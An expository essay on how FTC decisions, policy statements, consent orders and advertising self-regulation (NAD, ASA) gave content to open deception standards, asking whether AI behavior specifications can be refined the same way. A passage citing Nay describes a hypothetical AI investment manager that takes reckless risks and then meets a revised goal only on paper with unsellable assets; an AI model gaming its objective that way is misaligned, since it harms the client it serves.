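# How guidance, consent orders and case law give content to open deception standards, and whether AI behavior specifications can be refined the same way

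## Open standards, rules and the instruments that add detail

Consumer law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom prohibits deceptive selling in general terms. Lawyers call this kind of norm an open standard, because a court or agency decides what it means in a given case only when applying it. A lawmaker can instead write a rule, which fixes the content in advance so that applying it takes little judgment. For example, "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, while "drive no faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule.

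Over the past century, agencies, courts and industry bodies have added decisions, guidance, settlements and binding rules to the general statutory language on deception. A firm deciding whether it may run a particular advertisement will usually find more of the answer in that later material than in the statute. Companies that develop AI models now write general standards for how the models should behave, and they have a similar problem in working out what those standards require in particular cases.

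### The words of the law

The central American provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. As written in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, it declares "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" unlawful. In 1994 Congress added a test for "unfair". The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Congress added no test for "deceptive" to the section, but the FTC (1983) had already supplied one in a policy statement, under which a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point material to their choice.

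The European Union sets out its standard at greater length in the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD, which requires member states to align their national laws with a common text. Article 5 begins, "Unfair commercial practices shall be prohibited." A practice is unfair if it is "contrary to the requirements of professional diligence" and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the economic behavior of the average consumer, a hypothetical person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect.

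Articles 6 and 7 deal with misleading practices. Under Article 6 a trader misleads by giving false information, or by any presentation that "deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer", even if every fact in it is correct. Article 7 covers traders who leave out, hide or obscure "material information that the average consumer needs". Both articles apply only if the practice causes or is likely to cause the consumer to take "a transactional decision that ...".

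The UCPD also contains some rules. Its Annex I lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, and a court or authority that finds one of them need not assess its effect. Only the EU legislature can change the list, by revising the directive. Courts and authorities assess unlisted practices under the directive's general standards.

### One advertisement

In 2012 the FTC released a study of how consumers understood ads promising that replacement windows would save "up to 47%" on energy costs. Suppose a seller makes that claim, and a few buyers with old houses in cold regions save 47 percent while most save far less.

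Section 5 makes the advertisement unlawful if it is "deceptive". The claim is literally true, since some buyers saved 47 percent and nobody saved more. Whether it is deceptive depends on questions that the word itself does not settle: what an ordinary reader thinks "up to" promises, how many readers must misunderstand it, how many buyers must save 47 percent, and what evidence the seller must hold before printing the claim.

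The UCPD goes somewhat further. Article 6 lists "the results to be expected from its use" among the subjects on which a trader can mislead, and a claim can be misleading even if it is literally true. Article 12 allows courts and authorities to demand evidence for a factual claim and to treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence falls short. But the directive does not specify what share of buyers must save 47 percent. A survey would not settle the question either, because under the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, the average consumer test is not statistical, and national courts and authorities must use their own judgment to determine the typical consumer's reaction.

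By 2012, American practice had produced two different thresholds for "up to" claims in advertising. The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own review body, required an advertiser to show that an appreciable number of consumers obtained the maximum, and ten percent was enough, according to JD Supra's *FTC Up To 75% More Likely to Curtail "Up To" Claims*. The FTC set a much higher threshold when it charged five window sellers with making exaggerated and unsupported claims. Its settlements with them required scientific evidence that "all or almost all" consumers were likely to achieve the maximum savings.

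A seller could still promise a specific saving under particular circumstances. The FTC's *Serious Energy, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2012) gives the example of replacing a specific type of window in a building that has a specific level of insulation and is in a specific region. The seller then had to disclose those circumstances clearly and close to the claim, and prove that almost everyone in them would get the promised saving.

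This threshold's reach beyond the five firms is less clear. The FTC described it as "fencing-in relief", meaning order terms that go beyond the original violation to keep a firm from repeating it, so the orders did not necessarily state what Section 5 requires of other firms. The study gave the FTC a more general argument, because it indicated that many consumers expect to receive the maximum when they read "up to". After the settlements, the FTC also wrote to 14 window manufacturers and one glass manufacturer that had not signed orders but whose websites carried similar claims, warning them that they might be breaking the law. Window sellers now had a fairly definite idea of what the agency expected, although Congress had not changed the prohibition.

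### What a rule costs and what it saves

Congress could have written answers of this kind into the statute at the start. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the best-known account of when that is worth doing, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two forms by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while adjudicators give a standard its content afterwards. A rule typically takes more work to create, because somebody has to study the subject and settle the details first. A standard takes more work to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to work out what it requires, and so does every adjudicator who later judges the conduct.

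If cost were the only consideration, a rule would be the better choice when

number of applications > (extra drafting cost) / (saving per application).

In a hypothetical example from the window trade, a rule on energy savings claims costs the agency $2 million more to write than a general prohibition, mostly for surveys, engineering tests and hearings. Each application of the rule then costs $400 less, because a marketing manager can compare the advertisement with the text instead of paying a lawyer for an opinion. The rule is cheaper overall than the general prohibition only if it is applied more than 5,000 times ($2 million divided by $400).

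An application here means any occasion when someone checks conduct against the law, and very few applications are lawsuits. If window sellers check 2,500 advertisements a year against the rule, it pays for itself in two years. A rule for a sales practice that comes up 50 times a year would take a century to recover its cost, and the agency would have to pay to rewrite it long before then.

Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. Under a standard, a small seller who cannot afford a lawyer has to guess, and may drop a truthful claim or print a false one. This reasoning assumes that people respond to legal commands as rational choice theory predicts. Korobkin's *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) kept the economic comparison as a starting point but relaxed that assumption, so a break-even figure like the one above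 is best read as a first approximation.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Rules also tend to be over-inclusive or under-inclusive. An over-inclusive rule prohibits conduct that does none of the harm the lawmaker had in mind, and an under-inclusive rule permits conduct that does cause that harm. Suppose the window rule bans any claim of savings above 30 percent. It is over-inclusive because it stops a seller whose windows save 40 percent from advertising that figure, and under-inclusive because it lets a seller whose windows save 5 percent advertise 30.

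The calculation should include these errors. If the rule gives the wrong answer in one application out of a hundred where the standard would have given the right one, and each mistake costs $10,000, the errors add an average of $100 per application. The saving per application then falls from $400 to $300, and the break-even point rises from 5,000 applications to about 6,667. At four such mistakes in a hundred, the saving is zero and no number of applications would justify the rule.

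Rules can be detailed. The agency could write separate ceilings for each type of window, level of insulation and climate. Such a rule would err less often but take more work to draft and read. A court can also apply a standard crudely. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, therefore treated how detailed a legal command is and when someone supplies the detail as two separate matters. Deception law shows why this separation is useful. The window orders are as detailed as many rules, down to the insulation of the building, yet the FTC negotiated them after the sellers had advertised, and under a standard that stayed as open as before.

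### The instruments

Most of this later detail has come from seven instruments, which differ in who makes them, what legal force they have and how easy they are to undo.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided case | A court, or the FTC after a hearing | The parties; its weight in later cases depends on the court and the legal system | Appeal, a later decision or new legislation |
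| Policy statement | An agency | Nobody outside the agency | The agency replaces or withdraws it |
| Industry guide | The FTC | Nobody directly; the FTC must still prove a breach of Section 5 | The FTC revises or withdraws it, usually after public comment |
| Consent order | The FTC and a firm, by negotiation | Only the firm that signs | The FTC reopens it, on its own initiative or at the firm's request |
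| Trade regulation rule | The FTC, under powers from Congress | Every firm under the FTC's authority that engages in the practice | New rulemaking, a court judgment or an act of Congress |
| Self-regulatory ruling | A body that the advertising industry sets up | Firms that agree to comply | Appeal within the body or a later ruling |
| Sweep | Several authorities, checking many traders at once | Nobody by itself; cases against individual traders may follow | The authorities repeat it or follow it with guidance |

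In an administrative case under Section 5, the FTC's basic remedy is an order to stop. Civil penalties generally require more than a violation of Section 5 itself. Under the U.S. Code, a firm that violates a final order against it is liable for up to $10,000 per violation, which the government adjusts upward for inflation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A firm that breaks a trade regulation rule faces penalties if it knew, or the circumstances fairly imply that it knew, that the rule prohibited its conduct.

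Once the FTC has issued a final cease-and-desist order in a litigated case, it can also seek penalties from a firm that had no part in the case, if the firm actually knew that the practice was unlawful. Congress expressly excluded consent orders from this power in 1994. The 15 companies that received warning letters about their windows had good evidence of the FTC's opinion, but the five settlements could not make them liable for penalties.

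The FTC may also reopen and revise an order when the facts or the law have changed or the public interest requires it, and it has 120 days to decide on a firm's request. It took public comments on the window settlements before making them final, so people outside the negotiation had some chance to object.

In Europe, the directive allows industry bodies to police unfair practices, but complaining to one never replaces the right to go to a court or authority. A code of conduct can still gain legal force indirectly, because a trader that advertises that it follows a code and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it may be misleading consumers under Article 6.

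Legislatures also keep adding detail. The European Union's 2005 directive originally had 12 definitions. The version dated September 27, 2026 has 24, and the new ones include "environmental claim", "generic environmental claim" and "sustainability label".

### Behavior specifications

A behavior specification is a document in which an AI developer states how its models should behave. The developer uses it to train or evaluate the models.

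A developer who writes that a model should be honest, or should avoid causing harm, has written an open standard. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) supports doing so deliberately, because nobody can list the right action for every situation an AI system may meet, just as the parties to a contract cannot foresee every contingency. The paper gives an example of two instructions that are precise but under-inclusive. A client tells an AI investment manager to maximize her wealth at retirement, and it takes enormous risks. The designers then change the goal to maximizing the probability of a comfortable minimum, and the system reaches that minimum on paper, with assets that the client cannot sell without destroying their price.

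Nay proposed instructing AI systems through legal standards, such as the fiduciary duty of loyalty and care that an adviser owes to a client. Early evidence suggested that models could learn what such a standard means. OpenAI's latest model at the start of 2023 correctly answered 78 percent of the fiduciary duty questions he built from American court opinions, compared with 27 percent for a model from 2020. He also cited an experiment in which 52 programmers separately turned simple speed limits into code. Their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets when applied to the same driving data, so even a plain rule left room for interpretation.

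"Fiduciary duty" is informative, though, because courts have applied it in a long series of cases. A developer who borrows the term can draw on those cases, but one who uses "harmful" in a sense suited to chatbot conversations has no comparable record and would have to create one.

Kaplow's arithmetic may also give a different result for AI specifications. A widely used model applies its specification an enormous number of times, which favors settling details in advance. But a model may need very little extra computation to interpret a general word. If a detailed rule saved only a tenth of a cent per application, it would take two billion applications to recover the same $2 million of drafting, and the harm from wrong answers would probably matter more than the expense of interpretation.

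Agencies and courts worked out what "deceptive" means by deciding cases, publishing their reasons, drawing guidance from them and revising the guidance when it failed. Whether AI developers can refine their specifications the same way is an open question, and depends partly on how well each of these instruments worked in law.

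## 1914 to 1983: FTC case law and its summary in two policy statements

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, Section 5 prohibited only "unfair methods of competition" and did not contain the word "deceptive". Congress deliberately left the phrase undefined. A conference report said that a legislature trying to define unfair practices "would undertake an endless task". The FTC and the courts instead spent almost seventy years deciding case by case what was prohibited. The FTC then summarized the results in two letters to members of Congress, one on unfairness in 1980 and one on deception in 1983. It presented both as summaries of existing law, but two of its five commissioners believed that the deception letter changed the law.

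### Deception as unfair competition

The FTC began prosecuting false labels and advertisements almost immediately. Herrine's *The Folklore of Unfairness* counts misrepresentations to consumers in five of the agency's first ten cases, and cites a tally in which they account for 427 of the 846 orders issued up to 1928. The legal wrong in these cases was the trade diverted from honest competitors, rather than the deception of consumers itself. A firm that sold "Merino" goods containing only ten percent wool, for example, drew customers away from firms with truthful labels. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Winsted Hosiery*. It also let the FTC act when every firm in an industry used the same false label, because an honest firm should not have to mislabel its goods to stay competitive.

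*Raladam* (1931) showed that this theory gave buyers no protection if no competitor suffered. The FTC had ordered the seller of an obesity remedy to stop making misleading claims for it, and the Supreme Court set the order aside because the FTC had not shown any harm to competitors. In *Northam Warren Corporation v. Federal Trade Com'n* (1932), the Second Circuit read *Raladam* as confirming that the Act supplemented the antitrust laws. The court also saw no deception in paid testimonials, provided they were true.

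The Supreme Court accepted in *Raladam* that nobody could define unfair competition precisely and that its meaning would have to emerge from "the gradual process of judicial inclusion and exclusion". The FTC later quoted this phrase to describe how its own law had developed.

Congress responded to *Raladam* in 1938 by adding "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to Section 5, so that the FTC no longer had to show that a competitor had been injured. The amendment grew out of a campaign by consumer advocates for stricter control of food and drug advertising. Legislators argued over which agency should have that control, but according to Herrine they hardly debated the new general prohibition, and they did not define "unfair" or "deceptive".

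### Whose understanding counts

Almost any statement will mislead somebody, so the FTC and the courts had to decide whose understanding of an advertisement mattered. At first they protected nearly everyone. The Supreme Court wrote in 1937 that "laws are made to protect the trusting as well as the suspicious."

The most quoted version of this view comes from Clark (1944), in *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission*. Clark, a federal appeals judge, upheld an FTC order against the maker of a cosmetic called "Rejuvenescence Cream". He wrote that the law existed not for experts but for "that vast multitude which includes the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". In a partial dissent in *Gelb v. Federal Trade Commission*, he linked this protection to the 1938 amendment, which had given the FTC the job of protecting consumers directly.

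The same court still used the phrase in *Harsam Distributors Inc v. Federal Trade Commission*, a case about the label "Perfume Essence—Compounded in France". Someone in the perfume trade might have understood that only the essence came from France, but the average purchaser would not, so the FTC could reasonably treat the label as a claim that the whole perfume was imported.

In a 1963 case against a seller named Heinz W. Kirchner, the FTC set a limit on what counts as deceptive. It wrote that a claim is not deceptive merely because "an insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of its audience will unreasonably misunderstand it. For example, a baker who sells American-made Danish pastry is not deceiving anyone, though perhaps "a few misguided souls" believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

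Under this passage, the people misled must be more than an insignificant group, and their misunderstanding must not be unreasonable. Both requirements give the same result for Danish pastry, so the FTC did not have to choose between them. Twenty years later, its commissioners disagreed about whether the test was the number of people misled or the reasonableness of their misunderstanding.

The cases roughly indicate how many people an advertisement had to mislead before it counted as deceptive. Preston and Richards (1986), in *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising*, found that 9 percent of people surveyed had been enough in a 1952 case about an arthritis remedy, and 14 percent in a 1964 case about price tags on watches. When the FTC challenged safety claims for Firestone tires, the company produced a survey in which 85 percent of people had not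 understood the advertisement as the FTC alleged. The appeals court focused on the other 15 percent and said it would be hard to overturn the FTC's finding even if the figure were 10 percent. In the same case, the FTC dropped an allegation about a meaning that only 1.4 percent had seen in the advertisement. The percentages in later cases were typically higher.

Advertisers objected that small percentages prove little. Their agencies' trade association paid for a study in which 2,700 people at shopping malls each watched two short television excerpts, then marked statements about them as true or false. They got about 30 percent wrong, and they seemed to make such errors about all kinds of television, not just advertising. If the FTC had counted only misunderstanding above that baseline, Firestone would have won. But the researchers had measured mistakes about many different statements, so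 their figure isn't directly comparable to a finding that 15 percent of an audience took one specific false claim from one advertisement.

### Three factors for unfairness

The word "unfair" took longer to acquire a separate meaning. Until 1964 the FTC mostly called whatever it objected to "unfair and deceptive", without distinguishing the two, according to Beales, a former director of its consumer protection bureau.

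In 1964, while explaining a rule on cigarette advertising, the FTC listed three factors that it considered when deciding whether a practice was unfair:

- whether the practice offends public policy, as found in statutes, the common law or elsewhere;
- whether it is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous"; and
- whether it causes substantial injury to consumers, competitors or other businesses.

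The list did not specify how much weight each factor carried, or whether a practice had to meet all three. This hardly mattered for eight years, because the FTC rarely used the power. Then, in *Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled against the FTC, because the FTC had based its order on a violation of antitrust law and the Court could not uphold the order on a different ground. But the Court quoted the three factors with apparent approval in a footnote, and said that the FTC, like a court of equity, may consider public values beyond those in the antitrust laws.

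The FTC took this as permission to treat the factors as alternatives. A practice could now be unfair because it offended a public policy, even if consumers on balance gained from it. The agency proposed a series of ambitious rules on this basis, which brought it into open conflict with Congress. In June 1980, two senators wrote to ask what the FTC thought "unfair" covered.

### The Unfairness Statement of 1980

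All five commissioners signed the FTC's reply of December 17, 1980. They wrote that they had reviewed the decided cases and rules and drawn general principles from them. They then discussed each of the three factors.

They put injury to consumers first. It could make a practice unfair by itself, but only if it passed three tests.

- It must be substantial. Usually this means lost money or a risk to health or safety. A small loss can qualify if it falls on a large number of people, but offense and other emotional harm ordinarily do not.
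- Benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. A seller who leaves out complex technical data may make it harder for buyers to choose, for example, but may also be able to charge less. The FTC also counts the costs of a remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.
- Consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it. The FTC normally expects people to compare products and reject the bad ones, so it intervenes when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to doing that. In one older case, servicemen took home furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services.

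The 1964 list had mentioned substantial injury but neither of the other two conditions. Those had appeared in a 1979 rule on home insulation, and the commissioners now applied them in all cases.

Public policy became mainly a source of evidence. If legislatures or courts have already treated a kind of conduct as harmful, that helps to show that it injures consumers. The commissioners could still act on public policy alone, but only where the policy was clear, widely shared and set out in formal sources such as statutes or judicial decisions. They dropped the factor about immoral and unscrupulous conduct, explaining that it had turned out to duplicate the other two and that the FTC had never relied on it alone and would not in the future.

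In a 1982 letter to two other senators, the FTC recommended that Congress define unfairness in the statute, and further narrowed the role of public policy. The 1994 amendment put the injury test into Section 5, almost 14 years after the commissioners wrote it. The amendment allows the FTC to consider public policy as evidence but, according to Beales, not as an independent basis for finding a practice unfair.

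The FTC had meanwhile applied the test to real cases. *International Harvester* (1984) concerned a tractor maker that had not warned farmers that hot fuel could spurt from the tank and ignite. The accident rate was below 0.001 percent, which the FTC considered too low to make the tractors unfit for their purpose, so it found that the company's silence was not deceptive. It still found the silence unfair, because the injuries were severe, a warning would have cost very little, and farmers had no other way to learn of the risk.

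In 1986 the pest control company Orkin failed the same test, this time for a small harm to many customers. It had raised the annual fee on 207,000 contracts that promised customers a fixed price for life. Each customer lost about seven dollars a year, and the company took in more than $7.5 million from the increases.

Beales regards deception as a shortcut within this framework. A false claim about something important almost always injures consumers, who cannot avoid an injury they do not know about, and false claims rarely have benefits that could offset the injury. The FTC can therefore skip weighing injury against benefits when it proves deception. This is a reason to keep the category of deception fairly narrow, since the FTC does not consider the benefits of a practice once it falls into that category.

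### The Deception Statement of 1983

The second letter came out of a political dispute. James Miller, an economist whom President Reagan appointed to lead the FTC, told senators at his 1981 confirmation hearing that Congress should define deception to require evidence of consumer injury. Armstrong's *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s* recounts that the agency's oversight committee rebuked him and that its chairman, John Dingell, asked for an analysis of the FTC's powers over deception. Miller answered in a letter dated October 14, 1983. Three commissioners supported it, while Michael Pertschuk and Patricia Bailey, who had both signed the unfairness letter, dissented.

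Under the test in the FTC's letter, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about a material point. A seller can mislead through a statement, an omission or a sales practice. If the seller is targeting a particular group, the FTC takes the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group. A point is material if it is likely to affect what consumers choose or how they use a product.

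The majority supported nearly every proposition with a decided case. To show how the FTC identifies an implied claim, they cited a Listerine mouthwash label that promised to kill "germs by millions on contact" immediately before mentioning colds and sore throats. The FTC had concluded that the two phrases together suggested a remedy for colds. To show that the FTC sometimes needs evidence of what buyers think, they cited a complaint about unmarked craft goods on sale in Alaska. The FTC had dismissed it because its lawyers had not proved that shoppers assumed Alaska Natives had made the goods by hand. In another case, calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" did not count as harmless exaggeration when the seller's other claims were grossly inflated too.

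The letter kept much of the older law. The FTC still did not have to prove that a seller had actually deceived anyone. It would judge an advertisement by its overall impression, and a seller was liable if one of two reasonable readings was false. It would judge claims aimed at children or terminally ill people by how those groups understand them.

In her separate opinion in the FTC's *In the Matter of Cliffdale Associates, Inc., et al* (1984), Bailey set out the earlier formula, which she traced to a 1919 decision. Under that formula, a practice was deceptive if it had a tendency or capacity to mislead a substantial number of consumers in a material way. The majority replaced "tendency or capacity" with "likely", and the substantial number of consumers with the reasonable consumer. It kept the word "material" but now equated materiality with injury, calling them "different names for the same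 concept".

### A gas-saving valve under both wordings

*Cliffdale* allows a fairly direct comparison of the old and new wording, because an administrative law judge decided the case under the old wording and the commissioners then applied the new wording to the same evidence. Cliffdale Associates, a mail-order company in Connecticut, sold a valve called the Ball-Matic that let extra air into a car's engine. Its advertisements promised fuel savings of up to 20 percent and called the valve "the most significant automotive breakthrough in the last ten years", though it closely resembled devices the FTC had already acted against.

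| Claim | The judge, under the old wording | The FTC, under the new wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Every car needs one" | Deceptive, because it was false | Deceptive. Most cars built after 1974 would gain little or nothing, and the FTC could presume that an express claim mattered to buyers |
| Savings of up to 20 percent | Deceptive, because it was false | Deceptive. A reasonable buyer would expect average savings within the advertised range, and the best result in any scientific test was 11 percent |
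| Scientific tests prove the savings | Deceptive, because no such tests existed | Deceptive. Buyers could not easily measure the savings themselves and would rely on the tests |
| Testimonials come from independent users | Not deceptive, because the users' links to the sellers were not of a kind that would affect their credibility | Deceptive. Buyers would give less weight to praise from the sellers' business associates |

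The verdict changed only in the last row, where the FTC was stricter than the judge. The judge and the commissioners disagreed about whether a business connection matters to readers. That question arose under both the old and the new wording, so the new wording does not explain the difference. The FTC's decision does show how far accumulated changes had moved the law. In 1932 an appeals court thought that a truthful testimonial deceived nobody, even if the advertiser had paid for it. In 1984 the FTC ordered Cliffdale to disclose any connection to an endorser that readers would not expect and that might affect how much they believed the endorsement.

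For the main claims, the new wording required more explanation but led to the same result. The FTC had to decide what a reasonable person would expect from "up to 20 percent". It concluded that such a person would not count on any specific figure, but would expect the average to fall within the stated range and most results to be fairly close to the average. The commissioners relied on their own reading, with no survey to support it, though they noted that one would have been useful.

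The two tests might have given different results for a different claim. Some of the advertisements compared the valve to a "mini-computer brain". If a survey had shown that 12 percent of readers thought the device contained a real computer, the FTC could have relied on that number under the old wording, since nine percent had been enough in 1952. Under the new wording, it would also have had to decide whether it was reasonable to believe this about a small valve that fits into an engine hose, and it would have disregarded the 12 percent if it considered the belief foolish. A minority could still be enough if its belief was reasonable, because the majority wrote in a footnote to the 1983 letter that misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is deceptive.

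### Summary or change

Pertschuk and Bailey agreed that Cliffdale had broken the law but objected to the majority's test. They argued that the majority had raised the burden of proof while claiming only to clarify the law.

They first objected to the word "likely". Bailey quoted a dictionary that defined it as "having a high probability", whereas a tendency or capacity to mislead could be much weaker. The majority replied that the word only expressed the established principle that the FTC need not prove actual deception. Bailey answered that nobody had ever doubted that principle, so it could not be the reason for changing the wording.

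The reasonable consumer test worried them more. Pertschuk asked whether reasonable people buy diamonds or land from strangers without seeing them. Victims of fraud often admit afterwards that they behaved unreasonably, and he feared the new test would fail to protect the people dishonest sellers look for. Bailey expected defendants to argue about reasonableness in every case, so that the FTC would need surveys and expert witnesses even for simple ones. She also thought courts might borrow the "reasonable man" of accident law, who has a duty to take care, although consumer law had always allowed buyers to take sellers at their word.

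The majority's position had support in several recent cases in which the FTC had condemned an advertisement after finding that consumers could "reasonably" read it in a false sense. The dissenters accepted those cases but denied that they made it a requirement that reasonable consumers be misled. In their view, misleading reasonable people was enough to make an advertisement deceptive, but it did not follow that an advertisement that misled only unreasonable people was lawful. Both sides also cited *Kirchner*, the majority for its remark about unreasonable misunderstanding and the dissenters for its remark about insignificant numbers.

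On materiality, Pertschuk gave the example of a car advertisement with a false fuel economy figure. People choose a car for many reasons, so it might be impossible to prove that the figure decided anyone's purchase. In an earlier case, the FTC had called it irrelevant that customers would have bought the product anyway. The majority maintained that a likely effect on consumers' choices was enough and that it could often presume one, as it did with Cliffdale's express claims.

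The dissenters' account of the older cases is more convincing. The majority claimed only that its three elements matched the factors "actually used in most earlier Commission cases", and anyone summarizing most of the cases has to decide how to treat the rest, which here included those about credulous buyers. The majority fairly called the old formula circular, since defining a deceptive claim as one that tends to deceive gives a firm little help. But "likely to mislead" has much the same defect, and any extra guidance comes from the other two elements, which were the ones in dispute.

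The unfairness letter had changed the earlier law at least as much, by adding two conditions and dropping a factor that the Supreme Court had quoted, but it caused no such split among the commissioners. One difference is that they had said openly which factor they would stop using, and why.

### From letter to working test

Neither letter bound anyone when the FTC sent it. In 1984 the agency attached the deception letter to its decision in *Cliffdale* and the unfairness letter to *International Harvester*, and applied each as the legal standard for the case. Bailey pointed out in *Cliffdale* that the deception letter had until then only described how the FTC intended to enforce the law, and that it would now also govern how the FTC decided future cases.

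The courts still had to accept the new test, and the first important challenge came from sellers of desert land in West Texas. They had divided large tracts into parcels and resold them at 15 to 25 times what they had paid per acre, describing the land as a good, safe investment. An administrative law judge dismissed the complaint against them in 1982, but the FTC used the new wording to reverse his decision after issuing the 1983 letter. The sellers argued that the FTC had changed the rules after their hearing.

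Government lawyers answered in the FTC's brief to the Supreme Court, *Southwest Sunsites, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Federal Trade Commission* (1986), that the letter merely synthesized earlier cases. They also doubted that the sellers, believing the test was whether their advertising had a "tendency" to mislead, had held back proof that it was not "likely" to. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that had ruled for the FTC, had reached the same result by different reasoning. It read the new wording as requiring probable deception where the old wording had required only possible deception, much as Pertschuk and Bailey had feared. But a test that is harder for the FTC to meet does not hurt a defendant, and all the evidence relevant to the old test was relevant to the new one, so the sellers lost whether or not the letter had changed the law.

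Bailey's prediction about surveys was tested in 1992, when the Seventh Circuit reviewed an FTC order against Kraft. The company had advertised that each of its cheese slices contained five ounces of milk, and the FTC found that the advertising falsely implied that each slice also had the calcium of that much milk. Kraft argued that the FTC needed consumer surveys to prove an implied claim. The court applied the three elements of the 1983 letter and rejected the argument, holding that the FTC may rely on its own reading when an implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement.

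Armstrong, writing as deputy director of the National Advertising Division, concluded that the dissenters' concerns had been "largely unfounded". *Kraft* supports her on surveys, and Preston and Richards had already expected the FTC to keep measuring deception the same way. The fear that the FTC would protect gullible buyers less is harder to check, because the published decisions do not include complaints that its staff considered too weak to bring under the new test.

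## 1962 to 2026: Rulings of advertising self-regulatory bodies

Private bodies set up by the advertising industry, rather than the FTC or the courts, decide many disputes about misleading advertising, and they publish their reasons. The British industry created the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) in 1962. The American industry created the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971, in response to calls for government regulation.

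BBB National Programs, the nonprofit that runs NAD, keeps an archive of more than 6,000 decisions by NAD, its appeal board and a related body for children's advertising. As Armstrong explains, NAD applies the principles of the FTC's 1983 deception letter but only makes recommendations. It awards no money, and its decisions are not findings that an advertiser broke the law.

### A case at NAD

BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry’s Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025) sets out the procedure. Anyone may file a complaint about national advertising, except a law firm acting for a client it does not name. NAD can also open a case itself. Under the standard procedure, a company pays between $8,000 and $48,000 to challenge a competitor, depending on its revenue and whether it is a "National Partner" of the organization.

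The challenger lists every express and implied claim it objects to. The advertiser then has 15 business days to answer with evidence. The advertiser bears the burden of proof, as Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2025) points out, whereas in a lawsuit the challenger would have to prove the claim false. An advertiser may withhold trade secrets from its rival if it supplies a summary, but not its research on how consumers understand the advertisement.

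Each side can file one more response, and NAD may meet with them before it decides. If everyone uses the full time allowed, a case takes 70 business days, or about 14 weeks. A faster track for single, simple issues takes 20 business days. By comparison, the FTC's West Texas land case was still in the courts four years after the first decision.

The written decision summarizes both sides' arguments and gives NAD's conclusion and reasons. The advertiser adds a short statement saying whether it will comply or appeal, but may not use it to reargue the case.

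Appeals go to the National Advertising Review Board. An advertiser can always appeal, but a challenger must first persuade the board's chair that a different result is substantially likely. A panel normally has three members from advertisers, one from an advertising agency and one from outside the industry. It considers new arguments but not new evidence, and it does not defer to NAD's findings. In 2025 the panels upheld NAD in six of the eight appeals they decided, upheld it in part in one and overturned it in one.

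If an advertiser refuses to take part or comply, NAD announces this and refers the case to the government, usually the FTC. When the supplement seller Iron Rock Ventures did not say in 2026 whether it would comply with a decision, NAD told the company that it would refer the case to regulators, including state attorneys general, and to the platforms that carried the advertising, according to NutraIngredients' *National Advertising Division refers Iron Rock NAD+ claims to regulators* (2026). The FTC gives these referrals priority but reaches its own conclusions. It wrote in 1984 that approval from a self-regulatory group would not "automatically shield a company from Commission prosecution".

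### A case at the ASA

In Britain, the Committees of Advertising Practice (CAP), made up of industry organizations, write the advertising codes, and the ASA decides whether an advertisement breaks them. The ASA says its remit has included companies' claims on their own websites and social media since 2011. A separate board funds the system by collecting a levy from advertisers on their advertising spending.

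Complaining is free, and most complaints come from the public. In a formal investigation, the ASA asks the advertiser for its evidence, and the ASA's Council then decides the case. The law firm Wiggin describes a typical ruling, on an advertisement for a toy dog called WiggyDog. The advertisement showed what looked like real or AI-generated puppies and promised that the toy looked and behaved like a real dog. The company supplied no evidence that it did, so the ASA found the advertisement misleading without requiring proof that the toy was unrealistic, and ruled that the advertisement must not appear again in that form.

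A published ruling describes the advertisement, the complaint, the advertiser's response and the ASA's assessment. Either side can ask an Independent Reviewer to look at it, on the ground that new evidence has emerged or that the ruling or process was substantially flawed. The reviewer can send the case back to the Council but cannot overturn the ruling.

The ASA cannot fine anyone. It can name a firm that refuses to comply, ask media owners and platforms to stop carrying its advertisements, and refer it to Trading Standards, the local authority officers who enforce consumer law. It seldom has to take these steps. ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2025* (2025) reported that the ASA had enforced the outcome of 97 percent of formal investigations.

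### From rulings to advice

NAD's procedures do not make earlier decisions binding, but parties may cite them on appeal, and NAD may publish principles drawn from them. The FTC may depart from NAD's decisions, as it did with the window sellers' "up to" claims.

The ASA calls some of its rulings "precedent-setting". The UK bans advertising prescription-only medicines to the public, and sellers of weight-loss injections had tried to comply with the ban by not naming a product. In July 2025 the ASA ruled against an advertisement that showed part of an injection pen and offered a discount on a "once-a-week" treatment. ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* says this and related rulings established that all injectable weight-loss treatments are prescription-only, and that the phrase "weight-loss injections" or a picture of the device can be enough to advertise one.

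In another ruling, the ASA held Phlo Technologies responsible for the headline "Weight Loss Injections" even though an automated Google advertising tool had generated it, according to Mondaq's *After the ASA Upholds Complaints Against Nike, Lacoste and Superdry*. The same principle now applies to any advertiser that uses software to write its headlines.

CAP turns such rulings into general advice. In its 2026 article on AI-generated advertisements, ASA's *AI and Deepfakes*, it tells advertisers that the code applies regardless of how they make an advertisement. The law firm Lewis Silkin connects this advice to a ruling against the company Polyverse, in which the ASA had already applied the code to AI-generated images.

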